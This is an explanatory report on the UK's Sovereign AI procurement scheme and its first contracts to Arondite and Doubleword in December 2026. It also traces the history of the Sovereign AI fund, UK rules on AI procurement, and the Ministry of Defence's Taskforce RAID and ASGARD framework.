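# The first contracts under the UK's Sovereign AI procurement scheme, December 2026

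## What was announced on 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, named the first two winners of the Sovereign AI research and development procurement scheme. Arondite, a defence technology company, won £3.1 million for software that should let the armed forces switch between AI models without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword, whose software makes AI models cheaper to run, won £2 million to give government access to models on computers in the UK. Through the £180 million scheme, the government pays small British AI companies to develop technology for public bodies and test it with them. Sovereign AI, the government body that runs the scheme, also invests in British AI companies and gives them computing time.

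The two contracts come to £5.1 million, or about 2.8% of the scheme's budget. The next round opens on 7 December.

These figures come from *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), a press release issued jointly by the Cabinet Office, the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence (MoD). Narayan and two other ministers, Chancellor John Healey and Defence Secretary Wes Streeting, gave statements for it. Narayan had received the winners at 11 Downing Street, the Chancellor's official residence, the day before.

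Narayan, the MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, was a junior minister for AI and online safety until July 2026. When Andy Burnham became prime minister that month, he made Narayan the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Burnham also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved most of its work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

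### A scheme for more than defence

The Cabinet Office says the scheme "is not only about defence", but the coverage can make it look like a defence scheme. BriefTea's *British AI firms win first defence contracts under £180m scheme* calls both awards defence contracts, which is wrong for Doubleword. Tech.eu's *Doubleword and Arondite score multi-million-pound UK government contract wins* (2026) more safely calls them government contracts. BriefTea's mistake is understandable, because the government's own release has defence in its title, two of the three points at the top concern the armed forces, and the Cabinet Office's statement comes well down the page.

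Arondite's contract is for the MoD and accounts for about 61% of the money awarded so far. Doubleword's is for government in general and concerns the cost of computing.

The wider scope goes back to the launch on 31 August, when the government put the scheme's value at £100 million. In the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, ministers opened four competitions, each with a public body that has the problem in question:

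- health, with the Department of Health and Social Care, for AI that takes over routine work and coordinates care in the NHS
- computing, with the business department and a laboratory of ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, for ways to get more out of AI hardware
- defence, with the MoD, for secure connections between military data and advanced AI
- the security of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), with the National Cyber Security Centre

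Arondite's project fits the defence competition and Doubleword's fits the computing one. Narayan named no winner on 2 December for health or agent security.

### The summit and the Chancellor

The timing of the awards did much to link them to defence. On 1 December the government held its first Defence Investment Summit in central London, and the MoD published a strategy for drawing banks, investors and insurers into the defence industry. The Straits Times' *Britain vows more agile military procurement as seeks private finance* (2026) reported that Streeting promised a faster way of buying arms to replace what the Defence Secretary called a "complacent peacetime model".

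The government's release mentions two large sums alongside the contracts, both separate from the scheme's money. The first is the nearly £1 billion that private companies pledged to UK defence and resilience during the week of the summit. This is part of £16 billion pledged over a year, which includes loans and guarantees as well as direct investment in companies, according to Military Technologies' *UK publishes defence finance strategy as private pledges reach £16 billion* (2026). The second is the £298 billion that the government plans to spend on the armed forces over four years, an average of £74.5 billion a year. Arondite's £3.1 million contract is roughly one hundred-thousandth of the four-year total.

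Healey, the Chancellor who now backs the scheme, was defence secretary until the summer. He resigned on 11 June 2026, accusing Keir Starmer's government of committing too little money to defence and warning that its Defence Investment Plan risked making Britain "less safe", according to the AFP report in Space War's *Dan Jarvis named new UK defence minister* (2026). His successor, Dan Jarvis, held the post for less than six weeks. On 20 July, Healey returned to government as Burnham's Chancellor, as announced in the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), and Streeting took over defence.

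Healey, who had resigned as a minister over defence money, now had to find it. In October he said that "reprioritization" in other departments would fill a £4.7 billion gap in the Defence Investment Plan (Defense News, *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'*, 2026). On the day of the summit, The Straits Times still described the plan's funding gaps as unresolved. The £298 billion is therefore best read as planned spending, with some of the funding in doubt.

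In his statement on the two winners, Healey argued that every pound for defence "must work twice", by equipping the forces and by bringing business to British companies.

### The terms behind the two contracts

Both projects concern what happens to an AI model after its developer has trained it. Training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, is long and expensive. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce something, such as a translation of a menu that a traveller has photographed. A developer pays for a training run once, but each request adds to the cost of inference, so that cost rises as more people use AI. Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, reported that Doubleword describes inference as a fast-growing share of what companies and governments pay.

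Suppliers usually measure that cost in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is often only part of a word, so a model might handle "breadmaking" as "bread" and "making". Suppliers charge for the text that goes in as well as the text that comes out. Each token costs very little, but customers use huge numbers of them. To take invented figures, a department that uses 100 billion tokens a year at £2 per million would pay £200,000, and halving the price would save it £100,000.

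Doubleword's contract is about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. The supplier of a closed model can raise its price, withdraw it, and see who uses it and for what. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it without depending on the supplier in these ways. Large models need costly specialised chips, however, so the price of running them matters a great deal to a government that wants to host its own. Many developers who publish a model's weights still keep its training data to themselves.

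Arondite's work has to suit "edge" computers, which are located where they are used, such as in a vehicle, on a ship or in a soldier's pack, rather than in a distant data centre. A satnav with downloaded maps is an everyday example, because it still gives directions without a phone signal. Military units often have a weak connection or none, so a model they can reach only through the internet may be unavailable when they most need it. However, a small computer with limited power can run only a smaller model, or a large one slowly.

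Governments can support a company in several ways, including grants, equity investments and development contracts. If a town council gives a local baker £5,000 towards a new oven, that is a grant. The baker must spend the money on the oven, but owes the council no bread and no share of the profits. If the council buys a fifth of the bakery, that is an equity investment, and the council gains or loses as the bakery's value rises or falls. If it pays the baker to develop a loaf that stays fresh for a week in school kitchens, and then tries the loaf in two schools, that is a development contract. The work addresses a problem the council has, but the council gets no stake in the bakery, and the loaf may not stay fresh for the full week.

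Arondite and Doubleword have contracts of this last kind. Companies in the scheme own the intellectual property they create and can sell the results elsewhere. Sovereign AI also makes equity investments, like a venture capital fund, but those are separate from the £180 million scheme. The government therefore gets no stake in either company for its £5.1 million.

### What is settled and what is hoped for

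The government awarded both contracts only this week, so almost everything of interest about them has yet to happen. The table separates what was already true on 2 December from what the companies and ministers hope to achieve.

| | Settled | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Arondite | A £3.1 million contract with the MoD as the customer | AI models from many suppliers that the forces can change without replacing the systems underneath; AI that works in front-line conditions |
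| Doubleword | A £2 million contract lasting 18 months | Government use of leading open-weight models on UK computers; a 50% cut in the cost of each unit of AI output |
| Both | All project development to take place in the UK; the companies keep their intellectual property | Technology that other public bodies and commercial customers will buy |

Developing the software in Britain is so far a commitment, since most of the work has yet to happen. The commitment is also narrower than the word "sovereign" might suggest, because it does not require the AI models to be British. Arondite aims to accept models from a wide range of suppliers, and Doubleword will run models that other developers have published. If the projects succeed, the government will have more control over where its AI runs and more freedom to change supplier.

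The official wording sometimes presents hopes as facts. Doubleword "will aim" to make computing cheaper, which is a fair description of a research project. But the Cabinet Office writes of Arondite's work that British troops "will get" AI that works in the toughest front-line conditions, as though the outcome were certain. Both statements describe the purpose of a development contract, which can fail.

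Even if Arondite's system proved itself in trials, the MoD would still have to decide whether to buy it at scale. At the August launch, the UK government described the scheme as one for demonstrators, meaning technology that has moved beyond early research and is ready for trial in real conditions before wider deployment. It also described the first competitions as a test of how the scheme works.

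Some of the achievements in the announcement are real but predate the contracts. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and the army's 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Cobalt, Arondite's software for connecting and directing military systems, and the new project will add two AI capabilities to it. Arondite also has a multi-million-pound deal with the Royal Navy, separate from the £3.1 million, that puts its software into use across the Commando Force. The MoD announced that deal on 12 November in *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026). Doubleword had already tripled the efficiency of inference on Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol. Fergus Finn, its chief technology officer, said that the gain "came from software alone", as Wraight reported. These results help explain why the two companies were plausible choices, but they are not results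 of the scheme, which had not yet paid for anything.

Arondite tripled its staff to 80 in 2026 and expects to employ 150 people by summer 2027. It also plans to spend £35 million over five years in connection with its first foreign office, in Oslo.

Doubleword's 50% cut is the easiest of these hopes to check because it is a number. Its value to the taxpayer depends on how much AI the government uses. At the invented price of £2 per million tokens, a 50% cut saves £1 per million, so the savings would match the £2 million contract only after two trillion tokens. That would take many years if the government used AI sparingly, but could happen much sooner if large departments used it every day. The case for the contract rests largely on the expectation of such widespread use.

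## How government came to back British AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The procurement scheme is the newest part of a policy that began in January 2025. Ministers first promised a team to support British AI companies, then gave it a budget and made it an investor. They did not ask companies how the government might also become their customer until April 2026.

### From a plan to a fund

On 13 January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham later abolished, published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for making more use of AI. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the plan, and the government accepted most of his 50 recommendations, according to A&O Shearman's *Government announces new AI Opportunities Action Plan*. One recommendation was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which would form joint ventures with private companies, invest in AI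 companies and help young ones get started, according to Hogan Lovells' *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised Parliament a team that would work with the agility of the Vaccine Taskforce and help "national champions" get computing power, data and staff. The taskforce had ordered Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 before anyone knew which would work. It was mainly a buyer, so Kyle's comparison suits the later procurement scheme better than the investment fund that came first.

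The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave DSIT £2 billion to carry out the Action Plan, including up to £500 million for the unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the unit was to work with the British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that supports smaller companies. The £500 million was a maximum, and ministers kept the words "up to" in a January 2026 progress update quoted in TechRound's *UK Government Launch Sovereign AI Unit*.

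An early competition under the Sovereign AI name was far smaller. On 11 August 2025 Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, opened a £1.6 million round of grants for proof-of-concept projects. Its briefing for applicants, *Sovereign AI* (2025), required each project to cost between £50,000 and £120,000, last no more than three months and finish by 31 March 2026. The £1.6 million would cover the full cost of 13 projects at the upper limit. The themes included new materials, chip design and defence. One project the agency suggested was a small model that interprets images and text on edge computers, which is close to what the MoD now wants from Arondite.

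In March 2026 the Treasury announced that a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund would open the following month (UK government, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*). This was the money from the Spending Review, and the fund is the same body as the unit. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, launched it on 16 April at Wayve, a London self-driving technology company. She promised to combine "the speed of venture" with the strength of the state (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). By the launch, ten months after the Spending Review, the fund had made two direct investments.

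By May it had named three companies it was investing in, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Callosum builds systems that help advanced AI run smoothly, Ineffable Intelligence develops learning algorithms meant to discover new knowledge, and Isomorphic Labs, founded in 2021 by Google's parent company, Alphabet, designs medicines.

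Healey enlarged the fund in his October Budget, though official accounts differ on the amount. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) puts the increase at £60 million. A month later the Cabinet Office put it at £140 million. The procurement scheme grew by £80 million between August and December, exactly the difference between the two figures, so the larger figure probably includes the scheme.

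### Asking companies about contracts

In the month the fund launched, the government also published a request for information, a notice asking possible suppliers for their views before a public body decides what to buy. Stotles' *Request for Information* reproduces the notice, which had a value of £80 million and a deadline of 16 May but offered no contracts. Officials wanted to know whether a competition for AI start-ups would work and how to design it.

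They had in mind contracts worth up to £5 million, lasting 12 to 24 months, that would each produce a demonstrator rather than a finished product. The company would own both the intellectual property it had before the project ("background") and any it created during the project ("foreground"). The government would keep the right to use the foreground property but would take no share of the money the company made from it.

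The £5 million limit was more than 40 times the maximum cost of an Innovate UK project the year before. The scheme kept much of the proposed model. Both December contracts are within the limit, and Doubleword's 18-month contract is in the middle of the proposed range. But the budget more than doubled, from £80 million to £180 million.

### What companies get and what the state gets back

Private venture capital funds offer money, advice and contacts. Sovereign AI also offers several things that only a government can, listed in its *Offer Beyond Investment*. Sources differ on the size of its equity investments. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) gives a range of £1 million to £10 million, while 150sec, a start-up news site, reported at the launch that the fund's website gave a maximum of £20 million.

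| Support | What the company gets | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Usually £1 million to £10 million | Shares, which gain or lose value with the company |
| Supercomputer time | Up to 1 million GPU hours, free | AI research in the UK; in some cases, perhaps, an option to invest later |
| Grants | £1 million to £9 million for a dataset or an automated laboratory | Access to the result for other companies and researchers |
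| Visa costs | Repayment of fees and surcharges for staff from abroad | Specialists in research jobs in the UK |
| Contracts | Payment to develop and test a product | A demonstrator, and the right to use what the company creates |

A GPU hour is one hour's use of one of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A million GPU hours would run 1,000 chips for about six weeks. At the launch, six companies that had received no equity investment, including Doubleword, got time on the public supercomputers, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

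Demand soon far exceeded supply. In three months Sovereign AI received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, and in June it doubled the computing time available to start-ups (Sovereign AI, *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs, so it could supply only about 48 million GPU hours in a year, even if it ran without pause and served nobody else.

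Companies pay nothing for the computing time, but they must carry out substantial AI research in the UK, pass background checks and obey the law, including copyright law. Kendall said that the fund had signed five "right of first refusal" deals, which give it the first chance to invest when a company next raises money. One of the five companies uses AI to tackle Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. It sounds like Prima Mente, one of the six companies that received computing time, so some companies may have given the fund this right partly in return for the free time.

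The grants are meant to create things that many companies need but none would build alone, such as automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments chosen by software. In its call for applications, Sovereign AI offered to pay up to the full cost if the creator made no commercial use of the result and opened it to everyone on equal terms. A company that wanted to profit from the result would normally receive half the cost, or at most 70%, and had to raise the rest from private sources. The first round was worth £9 million, with plans for up to £160 million over four years.

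Help with visas costs less but can matter a lot to a small company. Sovereign AI repays visa application fees, the health surcharge and the charge that employers pay to bring in skilled workers. Kendall also promised visa decisions within one working day and up to ten free visas for research staff. The fund also pays the legal fees for start-ups registered abroad that want to become British companies.

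### Agon, a company in which the state owns shares

On 23 November 2026 Sovereign AI and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), a government fund for technology with both civilian and security uses, announced their first joint investment. It went to Agon, a London company that builds a virtual battlefield for military AI. Developers can use it to test whether a system copes with a mass drone attack or keeps working after an enemy has cut its communications. Such tests are slow and expensive in the real world, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026).

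Agon raised $70 million in all, at a valuation of $450 million. It now plans to train AI models as well as test them. "We have built the gym," its chief executive, the former army officer Tristam Constant, said in Fox and Lion's *Agon raises $70m Series A for European defence AI lab* (2026).

The government has not published its share of the $70 million, as Wraight (2026) pointed out in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*. Together, all the investors in the round bought at most about 16% of Agon, and the state funds bought only part of that. An investment of £10 million would have bought around 3% at the exchange rate of the time.

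A holding of that size gives the public a chance of profit but very little control. Agon is also less British than the word "sovereign" suggests. It has a second office in Berlin, its investors include the American firm Lux Capital, and Constant talks of building "in Europe, for Europe". The government's main protection against a foreign takeover of Agon would be the National Security and Investment Act, however many shares the government held. The Act requires companies to notify the government of certain takeovers in 17 sensitive areas, including AI and defence, and allows ministers to block them.

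### The argument for the policy

Ministers worry most visibly about dependence on foreign suppliers, whose governments can restrict exports. Narayan said in October that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Kendall was more hopeful in April, saying that Britain should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", adapting a goal from Clifford's plan. Healey went further in his Budget speech, telling MPs that the need for the state was nowhere clearer than in AI (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*).

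Another worry is that successful companies will leave. A British start-up that needs more capital, more computing power or bigger customers may find all of them in the United States. If it moves, many of the jobs, tax and later profits move too, even though British universities trained the founders. Kendall told founders her mission was to make sure they never had to choose "between your ambition and your home". The free computing time, the visas and the legal fees serve that aim by making it cheaper to stay in Britain or come back.

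The case for contracts is that they address a problem that investment does not solve. Large buyers want evidence that a supplier's product works and that the supplier will still exist in three years. A start-up has trouble showing either until somebody buys from it. When the UK government announced the August competitions, it said that smaller companies miss out on public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash reserves or track record of larger ones. Chris Ward, then a Cabinet Office minister, had admitted the same in March, writing in *Modernising public procurement* that doors had been "effectively closed" to many small businesses and start-ups.

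If a public body buys from a company early, the company earns revenue and can show later customers that its product works. The April request for information also predicted that private investors would follow, because a government contract makes the company a less risky investment. Public bodies spend about £400 billion a year on contracts, so even a small shift towards start-ups would be worth more than the whole Sovereign AI budget.

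The security and growth arguments do not always support backing the same companies. The best company to keep in Britain for growth might make software for advertisers, while a department worried about dependence might do best to buy from a reliable French or Canadian supplier. Ministers can switch between security and growth in speeches, but the rules on public contracts treat them separately.

### A direction to favour British suppliers

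On 26 March 2026 the government announced that it would treat AI as critical to national security, along with steel, shipbuilding and energy infrastructure. In the press release, *British shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure to be prioritised*, ministers promised guidance that would put British business first "where necessary to protect our national security". *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes this as a directive for departments to prioritise UK suppliers.

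The rules, published on 19 June in the UK government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), were much weaker than that. A department must look through its planned purchases for large AI contracts, assess the security risks and talk to DSIT, which was then the lead department for AI. After that, the department should consider whether to use the national security exemption in the Procurement Act 2023. The exemption frees it from some or all of the usual rules on competition and openness, letting it, for instance, approach a British supplier directly.

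AI contracts do not automatically qualify for the exemption. A department must justify each use and should keep a written record of its reasons. It cannot use the exemption to gain an economic advantage, so creating jobs in Leeds, for example, would not be sufficient justification. It must also still comply with trade agreements, including the duty not to discriminate against suppliers from countries that have signed them. The government says suppliers from close trading partners will often be well placed to win contracts.

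For AI, the guidance covers purchases worth £5 million or more in these areas:

- hardware, such as chips and data centres
- AI in essential services, such as energy, water and health
- AI that handles sensitive or personal information

Military AI has no separate entry. The Arondite and Doubleword contracts are both below the threshold, so the direction cannot explain why the two companies won them. It would matter more if the MoD or another department later decided to buy one of their products at scale.

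### Objections to the policy

In *The UK's £500m Sovereign AI Unit*, Policy Connect, a think tank in Westminster, welcomed Sovereign AI but doubted that it was enough. It argued that Britain "needs a great deal more than a £500m fund", beginning with new legislation. The fund is indeed small compared with other technology spending. British AI start-ups raised £6 billion of venture capital in 2025, according to a DSIT statement in Computer Weekly, so the fund's original budget equals about one month of that investment. The government has pledged up to £750 million for a single supercomputer in Edinburgh. The largest American technology companies each spend tens of billions of pounds a year, much of it on data centres for AI.

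The fund will spend only part of its money on shares. If the £160 million of planned grants and the £180 million of contracts come out of its budget, less than half will be left for shares, even after the October increase.

Kendall answered that the fund "isn't just about access to money" and that the state can offer help that no investor can. This argument is strongest for small companies that can compete on clever engineering, such as Doubleword, which makes existing chips do more work and may need a supercomputer and a willing customer more than capital. It is weak for companies that want to train models to rival the best American ones, because no British public computer is big enough.

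It is also hard to call AI "sovereign" when the chips, and often the models, are foreign. The government concedes in its June guidance that Britain's supply of advanced hardware is highly dependent on a small number of global companies. The University of Bristol built Isambard-AI with two American companies, HPE and Nvidia. Even the October package that was supposed to reduce dependence includes up to £200 million of credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models in a new biosecurity laboratory.

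Ministers reply that they are building up British hardware where it matters most and will rely on trusted partners for the rest, the position Kendall took in the foreword to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). In November, Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank invested in Fractile, which develops AI chips in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Fractile's chips are still in development. Even a British design needs a factory to make it, and the most advanced chip factories are all abroad.

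Some kinds of dependence on foreign suppliers are much more dangerous than others. If a foreign company withdraws an online AI service, its users lose it the same day, but if one stops selling chips, those already in British data centres keep working for years, as do any open-weight models that run on them. Running models in Britain therefore gives the country time to find another supplier, though it doesn't guarantee access to the next generation of chips.

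Critics of industrial policy have long argued that governments are bad at picking winners because they spend other people's money and may favour companies that bring ministers good publicity. After the November 2025 Budget, Alessandro Maiano, co-founder of the investment fund Wilbe, raised the related concern in City AM's *Autumn Budget* that taxpayers fund the riskiest stages.

Kendall evidently expected the complaint. She stressed at the launch that an investment committee decides whom to back, free from political interference. The fund's chair, James Wise, is a professional investor who remains a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton. His experience gives the fund expertise, but his role at Balderton could create a conflict of interest if the firm owned shares in an applicant. Ministers still have a say in the kind of company the fund looks for. Healey announced in October that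 it would expand into "physical and industrial AI".

Private investors provide a further check, since they lose their own money if they choose badly. The venture capital firm Northzone led Agon's $70 million round, and several others joined it. But if experienced investors were ready to provide most of the money, Agon might well have raised the rest without the government, and public money would then have changed little. The fund would make more difference by backing companies that private investors had turned down, though it would also be most likely to lose money on those companies.

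The fund's results will not be clear soon, because it made its first equity investments in spring 2026 and a start-up often takes most of a decade to succeed or fail. Until then, the public can judge the fund only by the companies it chooses and the prices it pays, and the government has not disclosed the price of its investment in Agon.

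## June 2026: the armed forces set up an AI taskforce

Sovereign AI is paying for Arondite's project, but the armed forces have wanted something like it since June. On 10 June 2026, during London Tech Week, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, to get AI into military use quickly. That day the MoD's leaders also wrote to everyone in defence, promising to look for a way to buy AI that would not tie the forces to one supplier. Healey, who signed the letter as defence secretary, resigned the next day.

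### A short line to the top

Military and technical experts run the taskforce, which reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton held that post at the launch. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* mentioned "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls" but did not list them. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, Knighton (2026) said the team can recruit specialists outside the usual process, sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision-makers.

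Neither the announcement nor the speech gave a limit on what the taskforce may spend on its own authority. The government said the taskforce must still follow the MoD's rules on AI safety, and promised an advisory group of technical, ethical and operational experts. But Knighton wanted the forces to take bigger risks where the possible gain was bigger.

The taskforce has a protected budget of £100 million over four years, according to the Ministry of Defence in *The Defence Investment Plan*. That is about one pound in every 3,000 of planned defence spending. The plan has three other sums specifically for AI:

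- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which supplies software to help people across the MoD make decisions, and for related work
- £80 million for software that helps army commanders
- £20 million for handling the data from underwater surveillance

Larger programmes also contain AI, so the £300 million total understates what the MoD will spend on it.

Knighton said he had worked hard to make the taskforce narrow its focus. It has four problems to work on, in sprints of six to nine months:

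- Making sense of intelligence. Analysts receive more satellite images, electronic signals and battlefield reports than they can read. Knighton's example was Ukraine, which moved and hid its air defences in the days before Russia invaded in 2022. With an AI system that searched all the incoming data at once, Russia might have found them again.
- Mapping the electromagnetic environment, meaning the radio, radar and jamming in an area. A commander whose drones keep losing their signal could, for instance, see on a map where the enemy's jammer probably is.
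- Planning operations. Knighton wanted to start with several AI agents working together at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas. To plan an evacuation, one agent might check which aircraft are free while another works out routes and fuel.
- Directing swarms of drones. One operator might send 20 drones to search a stretch of coast, and if one crashed, the others would cover its part.

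Knighton admitted that most of this is not technically difficult. He said of the intelligence work, "Frankly, we should be doing this already." He blamed old computer systems, among other things.

The harder task is keeping up with new models. Knighton told his audience that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 the day before. It already led on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions written by academics, beating the previous day's leader by 10%. He argued that forces able to adopt new models every six months or sooner would have a clear advantage, and that those that could not would lose. An army that has to rebuild its planning software for each new model cannot adopt them that quickly.

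### The letter to everyone in defence

The Ministry of Defence published the letter as *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). Its five signatories were Healey, Knighton, the department's top civil servant and the heads of arms buying and nuclear defence. Much of it is about people and data. It encourages all staff to use AI and take training within a year, and promises that every major exercise will include AI. Three other promises help to explain the Arondite contract.

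The most relevant is to "look to create" a fast way of buying that is modular, has an open architecture and avoids vendor lock-in. In a modular system, users can replace one part without changing the rest. An open architecture lets any supplier build parts that connect to it, much as any manufacturer's kettle fits a British wall socket. Without these features, a buyer can become locked in to one supplier. If a headquarters builds its planning software around one company's model, it may have to rewrite its instructions, convert its data and retrain its staff to use another. The supplier can then charge more when the contract is renewed.

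Another aim in the letter is to make frontier models, the most capable available, usable "across all classifications". The UK government classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Staff who work on secret networks cannot log in to a commercial chatbot over the internet, so the model has to be installed on computers approved for secret information. If the installation takes months each time, the people with the most sensitive work will always have older models than their colleagues. The MoD expected the first version of a cloud for secret information, serving the whole of defence, later in 2026.

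The third promise was to work with the US government to get access to American frontier models. Knighton said that Claude had been central to American planning of the campaign in Iran, where it helped identify targets faster. The UK government was therefore asking for American help in buying from foreign suppliers, despite its worries about them. Software for switching models makes this less dangerous, because the forces could move to another model if the US government or the supplier withdrew one, though the replacement might be worse.

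All three promises are cautiously worded, and none has a date or a budget. The scheme's defence competition took up the first promise in August, since a common connection between military data and AI lets one model replace another. In December, the Cabinet Office wrote, in much the same language as the letter, that Arondite would help the MoD integrate "open, secure and modular AI" as part of efforts led by Taskforce RAID. It did not say that the taskforce would buy the result.

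The Ministry of Defence (MoD) has also worked on the AI Model Arena, which it says is a platform for comparing models from up to 100 suppliers on performance, reliability, robustness and security. These comparisons are of little use if the armed forces cannot switch to the model that does best.

Contracts can also cause lock-in, so good software alone will not end it. CSIS pointed out that the MoD's standard terms on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data or model weights. It recommended requiring suppliers to provide the tools and instructions for moving a system elsewhere. Without such terms, the MoD might own software that accepts any model while a supplier still controls the data it needs to switch.

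### Six and a half years to award a contract

The MoD used to take an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million, according to CSIS. If a new generation of AI models came out every six months, 13 would be released in that time. A purchase that took the average time and ended in June 2026 would have begun in December 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3.

The average does not describe every purchase. Arondite's £3.1 million contract is far below £20 million, and large military contracts include ships and aircraft, which take a long time to specify for good reasons. CSIS complained that the MoD buys software and AI through a process designed for such equipment.

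The UK Defence Journal reported that on 1 April 2026 the MoD began sorting purchases into three groups, each with its own target. The table shows these targets, as set out by Naval Technology, alongside the earlier averages that defence minister Luke Pollard gave Parliament (Pollard 2025, *Defence*).

| What the MoD is buying | Earlier average time to contract | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Major platforms, such as ships, tanks and aircraft | 6 years | 2 years |
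| Upgrades, such as communications, sensors and weapons | 3 years | 1 year |
| Software, AI and off-the-shelf drones | None given | 3 months |

These targets are for signing a contract, so the MoD could meet its three-month target for a piece of software even if troops then waited two years to use it. When Pollard was asked about the average time to delivery, he gave the average time to contract.

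### ASGARD and the £900 million that was £180 million

The army's main AI programme, ASGARD, is an example of faster buying. It is meant to shorten the time between spotting a target and acting on it. Knighton said soldiers were developing and testing it in Estonia in June, using AI agents and language models.

The MoD set up a framework, or list of approved suppliers, for ASGARD. Companies on the list can compete for orders but are not guaranteed any. CSIS and others put the framework's value at £900 million. That figure seems to come from an MoD notice. Allison's *MOD sets out £900m framework for AI decision tools* reports that the notice listed five categories of work, from combining data to computing at the edge, at £180 million each.

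The award notice from the Ministry of Defence (2026) gives a maximum of £180 million for the whole framework and describes this as a ceiling, not a commitment to spend. An MoD notice from June 2025 on the government's contracts website, Find a Tender (2025), gave the same total. The £900 million figure therefore probably comes from counting the same ceiling five times. The ceiling equals the budget of the Sovereign AI scheme by coincidence.

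A place on the list is worth little by itself. The award notice names 26 suppliers and values each contract at £1. The MoD says that 14 of the 26 are British SMEs, although the individual entries mark only 11 as SMEs. The rest include Deloitte, BT, Oracle and the American arms company Anduril. Arondite is not on the list, but the MoD can reopen the list to new suppliers.

Suppliers on the framework earn money through orders. On 26 February 2026 the MoD signed one with Rowden, an engineering company near Bristol that later became one of the taskforce's first partners. Find a Tender records a value of £4.27 million before VAT and a first term of about a month, which the MoD could extend by a year. The MoD had first announced its plans for the framework on 23 May 2025, nine months before Rowden's order. That is much shorter than 6.5 years but three times the new target for software. The order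 came only seven weeks after the suppliers joined the list.

### Free trials and few orders

Founders and investors had doubts within days of the taskforce's launch. In *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, Coulter (2026) quoted Craig Beddis, chief executive of the military simulation company Hadean, as saying that relying on "SME philanthropy through free trials and experiments is completely unsustainable". A small company that lends its engineers to an army exercise has to pay them whether or not an order follows. Hadean is one of the 26 companies on the ASGARD list, but that had evidently not resolved his concern.

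Andy Bloxham, a partner at the investment firm Foresight Group, warned that promising companies would run out of money or go elsewhere if contracts took years. Beddis said that Hadean was already selling to the American military and that start-ups "have to follow the money to grow". Both men have an interest in bigger and faster orders, but their complaint is plausible because start-ups were able to raise money from investors. European defence start-ups raised €2.3 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 total.

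Established suppliers also have a strong position. The ten largest take 39% of the Ministry of Defence's procurement budget, according to CSIS. The ministry's own figures show that it awarded 49% of new contracts without competition in 2024/25, the highest share since 2015/16. More competition may not solve this. In RUSI's *Dithering Labour is crippling Britain's defence renaissance* (2026), Trevor Taylor, a research fellow at the defence think tank, argued that competitions are expensive for innovative companies and may leak their expertise to rivals. He wanted small suppliers to get six-year contracts instead of one-year contracts with an option for a second year.

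Taylor's proposal is hard to combine with the 10 June letter. A six-year contract gives a small company time to hire and invest, but it commits the MoD to a supplier whose product may be out of date within a year. The MoD could compromise by buying the connecting software on a long contract and the models on short ones, but it would then depend heavily on the software's maker.

The government replied that the taskforce would make it easier for British companies to get into defence. It gave Rowden as the first example and promised a move from "strategy and pilots to delivery". Bloxham thought the taskforce was a credible attempt to work at the speed of software, but noted that it still depends on a purchasing system not built for that speed. After the Defence Investment Plan came out, *DefTech and the DIP*, by the trade body techUK, similarly asked for established programmes with clear routes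 to market.

The taskforce offers companies little directly. They can submit ideas through its "Industry Front Door", but the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* warns that this is not a procurement process, that it promises no future business, and that the team may not reply to everyone.

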